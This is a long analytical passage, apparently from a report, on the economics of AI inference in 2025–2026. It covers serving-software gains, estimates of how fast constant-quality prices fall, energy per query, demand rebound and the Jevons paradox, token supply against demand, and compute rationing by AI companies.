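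Speculative decoding greatly reduces this penalty. At 150 tokens a second per user, it cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on GB300s from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a factor of 21. This is much more than the threefold gain at a fixed batch size, because fewer steps per reply let the operator serve a much larger batch and still meet the speed target. In the Kimi example, a calibrated rack without speculative decoding could not reach 150 tokens a second for even a few hundred users, since delays and parameter reading alone take 7.9 milliseconds per token.

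Some software settings trade one kind of delay for another. Programmers working on SGLang, a widely used serving program, made it run decoding steps between long stretches of prefill. Total output rose 141% and the worst pauses between tokens nearly vanished, but the median wait for the first token went from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That wait is acceptable for an agent working overnight, but probably not for a person expecting an answer.

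### Measured gains on unchanged hardware

The best-documented gains come from MLPerf, a benchmark where companies submit results under common rules. NVIDIA compared its GB300 rack results from the September 2025 round with those from April 2026. In the "server" test, requests arrive over time and must meet response-time limits, unlike in the "offline" test.

| Test | September 2025 (tokens per second per chip) | April 2026 (tokens per second per chip) | Gain |
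|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

The widely quoted 2.7-fold improvement is the largest of the four gains, which have a geometric mean of 1.7. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than Llama, an older model that doesn't use a mixture of experts, and both models gained more in the server test. In September 2025 the response-time limits halved DeepSeek-R1's output, but by April they reduced it by only 18%. Much of the progress therefore came from handling live traffic better. Nvidia's software brought a further gain of up to 1.6 times between April and September 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

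Software gains are often larger and faster just after a new model launches, because the first software for serving it is immature. *NVIDIA Slashes DeepSeek v4 Token Costs By Up To 5x* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that software alone cut the model's token costs by up to a factor of five within about a month of launch. Part of such a gain only removes inefficiencies that the new model introduced.

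Engineers don't always tune software for older chips, as happened with Kimi K3 on the H100 generation. The same chips ran DeepSeek-R1 well because engineers had spent years tuning it for them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, so better software could probably make them run Kimi K3 faster too.

Software gains run out on mature combinations of chip and model. One set-up running DeepSeek-R1 on H200s did not improve in the four months to February 2026, and Patel and colleagues say it was already close to its theoretical peak. In the Kimi example, which uses newer hardware, the room for improvement depends on the number of users. With 10,000 users, the ideal rack produces less than twice as much as the calibrated one, so better code alone can't double output. With 1,000 users, who get faster replies, the ideal rack produces seven times as much.

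## How fast a given result gets cheaper

Better serving software lowers the cost of running a particular model. Developers also replace models with new ones that can often do the same task with far less computation. Estimates of how fast a given result gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers measure different prices over different periods.

The constant-quality price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a fixed level of performance at a given date, such as 75% correct answers on a particular exam. People often confuse it with other quantities:

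- the price per token, which ignores how many tokens a task takes
- the provider's cost, which may be well below the price or above it
- the price of the best result available, which rose three- to eighteenfold a year in the data of Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, while fixed results got cheaper

### What makes up the price of a task

The price of a task is the product of four factors:

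price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

The first two depend on the model and together determine model efficiency. The cost per operation depends on the chip, the electricity price and the serving software, and includes the cost of time the chip spends waiting for memory. The markup is the price divided by the provider's cost, and depends on competition and how much money the provider is willing to lose.

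In this invented example, an old model answers at once and a new one reasons at length first:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 10,000 | × 10 |
| Operations per token (billion) | 200 | 100 | × 0.5 |
| Cost per billion billion operations | $1.50 | $1.00 | × 0.67 |
| Markup | 2 | 1.5 | × 0.75 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.60 | $0.15 | × 0.25 |
| Price per 1,000 tasks | $0.60 | $1.50 | × 2.5 |

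The price per token falls by three-quarters, but each task uses ten times as many tokens, so the customer pays 2.5 times as much per task. The provider performs five times as many operations per task, which takes more chip capacity and electricity.

Real price lists can mislead in the same way. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) reports a test of eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by up to 28 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks. It must have used nearly seven times as many tokens, or a more expensive mix of them.

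A result can also get cheaper while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

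### Why two early studies disagree

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in March 2025. For six benchmarks, it took an older model's score, found later models that matched it at a lower price per token, and fitted a trend line. Prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell by a factor of 40 a year.

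The extreme figure rests on very little data. It appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a series of only four models over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The fitted line drops 53-fold in that time, which would be close to 900-fold over a full year if the fall continued at the same rate. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. One of the slowest series, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, has six models over 19 months and falls about ninefold a year.

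Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. They combined token counts from Epoch AI's tests with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit of a score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient c is the yearly change in the natural log of the cost among models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67, so the cost falls 5.3-fold per year (e^1.67 ≈ 5.3).

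The main results include only models that had a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, models that set a record | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

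The programming estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond models into groups by score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the strongest group but only 1.7-fold in the weakest.

They give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the market's first years, and they have far more models per benchmark. The third reason probably matters most. Leaving out the early years cannot explain the factor of 900, because the GPT-4o series falls entirely within the period they studied. Counting tokens doesn't explain much of the gap either. Epoch AI's study, as quoted on the blog Simian Words, found that the cost of running the tests fell about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference was 200-fold against 400-fold a year. But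 hardly any of the models in that study were reasoning models, so token counts matter more in later data.

### Estimates that include 2026 models

A later Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and is based on the cheapest way to reach each score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games.

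Prices also fall faster when a level of performance is new. The decline starts at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In their main example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. That is roughly an 80-fold fall per year, six times the average rate.

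Economists who track the whole market find much slower declines. They use a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and tracks the price of the same quality over time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other ways of handling measurement error give annual declines of between 29% and 59%. An index that follows the same models over time falls only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Prices at constant quality fall mainly when companies release better models at similar prices.

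*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a faster decline of 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, for February 2024 to October 2026. Its estimate gives more weight to heavily used models and includes 2024, a year of intense price competition.

| Estimate | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | lowest price per token for a given score | late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
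| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a benchmark, record-setting models | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 5 to 12 times |
| Roodman | lowest cost for a given score | since 2023 | 13 times |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | price per token, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 times |
| Zhu | list price per token, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

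The last two rows do not refute Roodman's 13-fold figure, because they describe the average price of quality across the market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest way to get one result. They also measure price per token, so they leave out savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task but found no clear decline. The data for that index cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot be used to test Epoch AI's result.

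Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, though the uncertainty is large. GPU rents rose by about 30% in the first months of that year. Higher rents may have offset some of the gains from better models, but seven months of list prices are not enough to show this.

### How much of the fall comes from better models

A falling price eases a shortage of chips or power only if it reflects less computation or better use of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these gains from changes in markup by using prices for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies sell access to the same one, and its lowest price should be close to the cost of running it. They then divide out the fall in hardware prices.

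| Contribution to the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total, record-setting models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Gap between all models and open-weight models (markup) | 1.15 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Remainder (algorithms) | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

Multiplying the contributions gives the total. The two remainders are close, but the markup estimates are not. For the AIME estimate to be right, markups would have had to fall more than fourfold in 19 months. Some of that gap probably reflects faster technical progress at companies with closed models than at their open-weight rivals.

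The hardware adjustment is also slightly off, though correcting it keeps the answer near three. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of computing falls 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means cost falls only 23%. That would leave a gain of about 3.5-fold for algorithms. Epoch AI's newer estimate, that performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, would leave 3.1-fold.

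An earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues instead compared old and new models at mid-2025 prices. Providers were running all of them on current hardware by then, so better chips could not explain the differences. For open-weight models, the yearly gain was three- to fourfold in a regression over many models, and about twelvefold when the analysis used only the cheapest model at each quality level. The choice of models therefore affects the estimate more than the hardware correction does.

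"Algorithms" here includes better models as well as batching, caching, lower precision and other serving techniques, so multiplying this factor of three by the software gains measured on fixed models would count the same savings twice.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a very different split. Du attributes −0.9% of the fall in token prices to GPU hardware and 103.7% to a residual, and concludes that software and architecture drive the decline. But the residual is everything the measured inputs don't explain, so it includes lower markups and any error in the hardware figure as well as better model designs and serving software. It also includes the effect of competition, which Du finds sped up price cuts in May 2024.

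The hardware share is implausible in any case. Du's main example is a 600-fold fall in the price per million tokens, from $60 in June 2020 to $0.10 in February 2025. If performance per dollar rose 30% a year, chips alone would have made computing 3.4 times cheaper over that period, which is about a fifth of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. Counting only GPU prices and ignoring performance could produce a share near zero, but Du gives no table or method for the split.

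### Energy per query

Energy measurements avoid the problem of markups. Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of threefold a year with *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025), which measured what models small enough to run on local machines achieve per watt. With the hardware held fixed, efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025. That figure appears to cover the whole two years, which would be only about 1.8-fold a year. This suggests that threefold a year may be too high for energy, but it doesn't disprove the estimate, because small local models may improve at a different rate from large ones.

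The energy a single query uses also depends heavily on how the provider serves it. Take the rack running Kimi K2.6 in the previous section. Its 72 chips, with their share of the other equipment, draw about 150 kilowatts. With 10,000 users at once, it completes 400 requests a second:

150,000 watts ÷ 400 requests per second = 375 joules per request ≈ 0.1 watt-hours

The same request takes 0.4 watt-hours with 1,000 users and 3.4 with 100. Lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens would also raise the fully loaded rack's energy use, to more than 3 watt-hours per request, or about 1 if the rack had already cached most of the prompt. These figures exclude cooling.

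Energy per query can vary more than 30-fold with the same model on the same chips. A company that reports a large drop in energy per query may have a better model, fuller batches or shorter queries.

### Why newer models need less computation

The arithmetic for each token and the data read from memory both grow with the number of active parameters, which are the ones a model uses for that token. Developers can save computation by getting the same quality from fewer active parameters or fewer tokens.

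Small models have improved a lot. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU. By September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 64%, according to Epoch AI's data. One reason is that training text is cleaner and better chosen, so a small model uses less of its capacity on unhelpful material.

Developers can also reduce the computation needed to run a small model by training it for much longer than would make sense if only training used computation. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), ten to a hundred times more training computation can cut inference computation by about a factor of ten. Suppose training a model takes 1 unit of computation and serving it over its lifetime takes 20. Spending 10 units on training to cut serving to 2 lowers the total from 21 to 12. If serving would have taken only 5 units, the same choice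 would raise the total from 6 to 10.5. Longer training therefore saves computation overall for models with many users.

In distillation, a related method, developers train a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one. The small model gets much of the benefit without having to discover the solutions itself. But somebody has to build the large model first, which is one reason cheaper versions of a capability arrive months after the original. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle, and that models below some size probably can't be good general agents.

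Sparse designs, such as the mixture-of-experts models described earlier, reduce the arithmetic but not the total size. They save processor time and electricity but not high-bandwidth memory, because all the parameters still have to sit in memory. Distilling a model into a smaller one saves all three.

Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at medium and high scores, and dense models did at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so their design may not be the only reason for their better value.

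Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the computation a task needs. The model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this mostly teaches models to use longer outputs well, so the gains require extra computation on every task. In charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times more computation during inference raised the score on the AIME math exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI replies that these charts have few data points and no numbers on the computation axis, and that training methods have probably improved since then.

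Epoch AI's stronger reply is that the high cost is temporary. A new capability often needs many tokens at first, and the next generation of models then gets the same result with far fewer. Later models can learn to reason more briefly, as Anthropic's Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The FrontierMath example shows how large this saving can be.

Training efficiency measures how much computation developers need to create a model of a given quality. Training a model happens once, while inference efficiency affects every use. The two can move in opposite directions, since training a small model for a long time uses training computation inefficiently but reduces the computation needed for each use. The best-known estimate of training efficiency, by Ho and colleagues (2024), covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for pretraining, the first and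 longest stage of training, halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year. The uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months roughly matches the range of two- to sixfold a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Other estimates are much higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range that reaches 60-fold a year.

The 2.7-fold figure for training is close to the threefold figure for inference, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this agreement as a reason to combine them. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the intervals around both figures are wide enough that the true values could easily differ by a factor of two.

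### Subsidies, benchmark training and bargain models

AI companies have lost a lot of money, so prices may have fallen partly because investors cover some of the cost. But a subsidy affects the trend only if it grows as a share of cost. If sellers went from charging ten times their cost to charging half of it over two years, that twentyfold change would account for a 4.5-fold fall in price per year. If the price fell 13-fold a year, a 2.9-fold yearly gain would still come from technology, including hardware.

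Markups matter most for new capabilities. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its R1 reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du takes this as proof that OpenAI's price reflected market power. DeepSeek's model may also have been cheaper to run, but a 27-fold gap suggests that the first price of a new capability can be far above its cost. Some of the very steep early price declines are therefore a poor guide to savings in chips and electricity.

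Benchmark-specific training is a more serious problem, because it makes a cheap model look as good as an expensive one when it isn't. Zhu tested the benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. The test could cover nine of them, and six behaved differently for newer models, as they would if questions had leaked into the training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the part of the price decline that comes from rising capability under two of the three statistical methods.

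If training for benchmarks explains much of the trend, costs should fall more slowly on tests that are harder to train for. Costs did fall more slowly in games than in mathematics, though developers may also have worked harder on mathematics. Even in games, costs fell at least sevenfold a year, so benchmark training is unlikely to explain most of the decline. Real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, which may get cheaper much more slowly than a benchmark answer.

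Looking only at the cheapest models also exaggerates progress because, as more models come out, one is more likely to set a record on a particular test by chance. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold, with an uncertainty interval that includes no fall. The 1.2-fold figure probably underestimates technical progress, since developers of the other models may have aimed for speed or for skills the test doesn't measure.

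A company that wants to know what a task could cost can look at the cheapest adequate model. But that model is a poor basis for estimating how much computing people use, because most customers don't switch to it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the price of constant quality fell 71% a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell only 17%, because they took most of the saving as better models.

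## Whether demand uses up the savings

More efficient AI frees up fewer chips and less electricity if people respond by using it more. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the extra use that results from a lower cost. If a model needs half as much computing per task and people then run 20% more tasks, total computing falls by 40% instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels a fifth of the saving.

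A rebound above 100% means total consumption rises, which is called the Jevons paradox after the economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for each job, yet coal consumption rose sharply (Fortune, 2026).

### When cheaper tasks need more chips

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then:

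tasks = A × price^(−ε)

total computing = computing per task × tasks

Here A stands for everything except price that affects demand. Suppose a better model halves the computing per task and the price per task halves too. The number of tasks then rises by a factor of 2^ε, and total computing changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2. Total computing therefore rises whenever ε is above one.

| Elasticity | Tasks | Total computing | Saving taken back | Rent per chip if no chips can be added |
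|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 41% | × 0.50 |
| 1 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | 100% | × 1.00 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | 183% | × 1.26 |

The last column covers the case where every chip is already busy and more can't arrive in time. The same chips then complete twice as many tasks whatever the elasticity, and the price settles where customers want that many. At an elasticity of 1.5, the price per task falls by 37% instead of half, and revenue per chip rises by 26%. In a shortage, the Jevons paradox leads to higher rents because total computing cannot grow. Electricity use does not fall either, since a chip that finishes one job sooner starts the next.

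### What the elasticity might be

The relevant elasticity is how strongly AI use worldwide responds to its price, but the available studies measure something narrower. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for rented cloud computers, including 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for groups of virtual machines, and about 0.5 in a study of machines rented at spot and on-demand prices.

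*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate for language models. It uses daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Several providers often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so the study could compare providers of the same model on the same day. A provider that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens.

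Many of those customers probably came from another provider of the same model, and OpenRouter's software chooses the provider for some of them, partly by price. The elasticity of the whole market should therefore be well below 1.1. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but that the response could be larger over several years because companies take time to decide where to use AI.

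Demand seems to have responded much more strongly to OpenAI's price cuts in summer 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, the company offered half-price access through OpenRouter to Terra and Luna, the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. On 30 July it also cut their list prices, bringing the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. At the full discounts, those figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, and customers spent more on each model than before.

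These numbers are weak evidence about the whole market. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, but about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' shares. The models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. After the half-price offer ended, their daily use averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer, and a lower price can't explain that further growth.

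### Better models also raise demand

Demand can grow even if prices don't fall, because a better model is useful for more things. This raises A in the equation above. The added demand uses the same chips, but it isn't rebound because efficiency doesn't cause it.

OpenRouter's history suggests how large this second effect may be. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that its volume grew about 13,700-fold, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The average price customers paid fell 17% a year, or about 40% over that period. With an elasticity of 1.1, that fall would have raised use only 1.7-fold.

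Using the 71% yearly fall in price at constant quality raises the figure to about 38-fold. But that index treats a better model at the same price as a price cut, so it already includes much of the effect of improved capability. Either way, most of the growth has another cause. Some of it came from customers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere, though the platform's volume grew no faster than the token count Google reports for its own products.

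Coding agents are the clearest example of new capabilities creating demand. SemiAnalysis dates their rapid growth to November 2025 and reports that long conversations with agents now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Token prices have fallen much more slowly.

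However, new models do not always expand the market immediately. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Two cheap, fast models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, seemed to add to total use, though the Grok model was free in one popular coding program. Demirer and colleagues tracked only the 20 days before and after each release, which is too short to see companies find new uses for a better model.

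Simple claims about the Jevons paradox are hard to test. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that AI shows the "Jevons paradox in action". The evidence was that token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But spending could also have doubled at flat prices if agents had become good enough to buy. Establishing the paradox would require showing that total computing is higher than it would have been without the efficiency gains.

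### How many tokens the world can serve

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI compared the supply of tokens with demand in the organization's opinion newsletter in May 2026. They estimated supply with the throughput model described earlier, assuming that all the Blackwell chips sold in 72-chip racks by the end of 2025 were serving Kimi K2.6. These chips numbered about 3.4 million and made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 0.5 billion with 128,000. With the AI model and prompt length fixed, supply grows about 3.4-fold a year.

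The estimate leaves out 60% of the world's capacity, which makes it too low, but it also counts every Blackwell chip as running inference, which makes it too high. If about half of all AI computing goes to inference, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the two errors roughly cancel.

The demand estimate of 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second starts from programmers:

- 30 million software engineers × 47% who use AI daily ≈ 14 million users
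- low case, based on Meta: 1 million output tokens per user per day ≈ 0.2 billion a second
- high case, based on Apple: 25 million output tokens per user per day ≈ 4 billion a second

The Apple figure is a reported spending limit of $300 a day for some engineers, converted to tokens at Kimi's prices. Those engineers may spend less than the limit on average, and few of the world's programmers have employers as rich as Apple. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, but that total includes both input and output tokens, which Emberson and Sevilla separated by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token.

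The research group Exponential View put all tokens sold at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. With eight input tokens for every output token, that is under 0.6 billion output tokens a second, near the bottom of the range.

Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year, based on token counts from Google and Exponential View. If supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year. The table shows how long supply would then last, treating both estimates as if they had the same starting date.

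| Prompt length | Supply (billion output tokens per second) | Time until demand exceeds supply, from 0.2 billion | From 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 | 3.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.8 years | already exceeded |

Estimates of how long demand will take to use up the savings range from "already" to more than four years, so the comparison can't show when a shortage would begin. The bottom row's estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a server that caches earlier requests can handle about three times as many coding agents as Epoch AI's long-prompt figure suggests.

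The deeper problem with the growth rates is that Google and the other companies counted tokens they had served, so the supply of those tokens must also have grown tenfold. The supply of tokens from a fixed model grew only about a third as fast, but companies could make up the difference by using smaller models, caching more of their input or moving chips from other work. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models were, so the same count is compatible with a severe shortage of large models or with none.

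### Counting the same gain twice

Capacity to run agents may be growing faster than estimated in May. According to Epoch AI's November index, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

Such an index has to test every chip on the same kind of work. The published summary does not name the model or the serving software, so the factor of 1.8 could reflect hardware progress alone or also include better software on newer chips. Hardware could easily account for it. In the AgentX tests, a B300 did the work of about 19 H100s on one model, though it counts as only 2.53 H100e.

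Capacity in this sense also refers to model calls, not finished jobs. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* makes the same distinction for its own, separate test, which measures speed and cost but not whether the agent fixed the bug.

Multiplying the 4.6 by the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms counts some gains twice, so the product, 14 times as many results of a fixed quality each year, is too high. The factor of three that Gundlach and colleagues found excludes only the gain in arithmetic per dollar, so it still includes gains from faster memory, better links between chips and serving software. It therefore probably already includes the factor of 1.8, whether that came from hardware or software.

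| Calculation | Yearly growth in fixed-quality results | Counted more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 3 | about 8 times | nothing obvious |
| 4.6 × 3 | about 14 times | memory, links and perhaps serving software |
| 4.6 × 3 × 1.7 (MLPerf software gain) | about 23 times | the same, and serving software again |

The first row is the most defensible, though it may be somewhat low for agents. Gundlach and colleagues used short exam questions, which gain less from extra memory than an agent's long conversations, so their factor of three may leave out part of the 1.8. The periods also differ, and the algorithmic gain is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

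The eightfold growth figure applies only if customers keep asking for the same quality and switch to the cheapest model that provides it, and most customers do neither.

### How companies ration computing

Companies that ran short of computing capacity in 2026 often limited use instead of raising prices. Anthropic, for example, metered use at peak hours in the spring. The blogger Martin Alderson listed other examples in March. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6, temporarily withdrawn three older models from Claude Code and switched off its suggested prompts. Its chatbot had been fully available only 98.9% of the time over 30 days, and staff blamed growth that was hard to forecast.

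Large customers faced limits too. In June, Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it lacked the capacity to meet demand, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens (Constantin, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, 2026). In November, users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot reported daily quotas and a limit of about 40,000 characters per input, which they blamed on insufficient computing power (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, 2026). Some subscribers to Google's expensive AI Ultra plan noticed a smaller quota after 1 December (TechRadar, *‘It is unacceptable’*).

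Limits on free users are weak evidence, because a company may impose them just to sell more subscriptions. Google's cap on Meta is much stronger evidence, because Google was turning away a customer that could pay.

The sellers also say they are short of capacity. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company remained "supply constrained". Andy Jassy of Amazon expected too little capacity in both 2026 and 2027. Both men have an incentive to describe demand as strong, because they need to reassure investors about very large building plans.

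### Dearer models beside cheaper tokens

Prices have fallen at the low end of the market and risen at the high end. In July, OpenAI cut Luna's list price by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra's by 20%, to $12. The price of Sol, the most powerful version, stayed the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The same month, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 5. Tunguz reports that the price of Google's flagship Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12.

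Emberson and Sevilla predicted roughly this in May. They expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, and everyday users to move to smaller models that were improving quickly.

Prices could also have changed for reasons other than scarcity. A larger model costs more to run, and a company can charge a premium for a capability that rivals lack. Fable 5 was also a better product than Opus 5, so customers were not paying more for the same thing. At the cheap end, competition from Chinese open-weight models pushed prices down. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 helped cut its own serving cost by 20% by working on the low-level code that runs it, but that is far too little to explain an 80% price cut by itself.

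OpenAI then offered Sol at half price on OpenRouter from 17 August, and its use jumped. The discount suggests that OpenAI had spare capacity for Sol, its best model, since it would otherwise have had little reason to cut the price.

### Where the savings go

Users can use up an efficiency gain without running more tasks, as benchmark costs show. A test's questions stay the same from year to year, so changes in the cost of running it come only from the models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running tests stayed flat or rose, even though the cost of reaching any given score fell sharply. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the cost trended upward by about 10% a year, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Evaluators used the whole saving to get better answers from larger models that reason for longer.

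Evaluators are an extreme case, because they have to test the newest models whatever they cost. Ordinary customers behave similarly, but to a lesser degree. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price developers paid on OpenRouter was fairly stable during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while the typical token came from a steadily more capable model. Even so, at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the best available, and translation went mostly to weak, cheap ones.

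Total spending on computing has risen very fast despite the savings. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A projection in Epoch AI's June newsletter put the big cloud companies' capital spending at $770 billion for 2026.

For any fixed set of tasks, efficiency will clearly remove the shortage. If the same capacity can deliver several times more of a given result each year, the work that strained the world's chips in 2024 is a small load today. Translation already looks like a use where people stop paying for better models once the results are good enough.

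The other reading is that efficiency changes how scarce capacity is used. Cheap models take over routine work, which frees chips for longer reasoning, larger models and agents. This reading fits most of 2026 better. Results of a fixed quality kept getting cheaper, but if efficiency had been removing the shortage, GPU rental prices should have fallen too. Instead they rose in the first months of the year, and Google was still limiting a major customer's usage in June.

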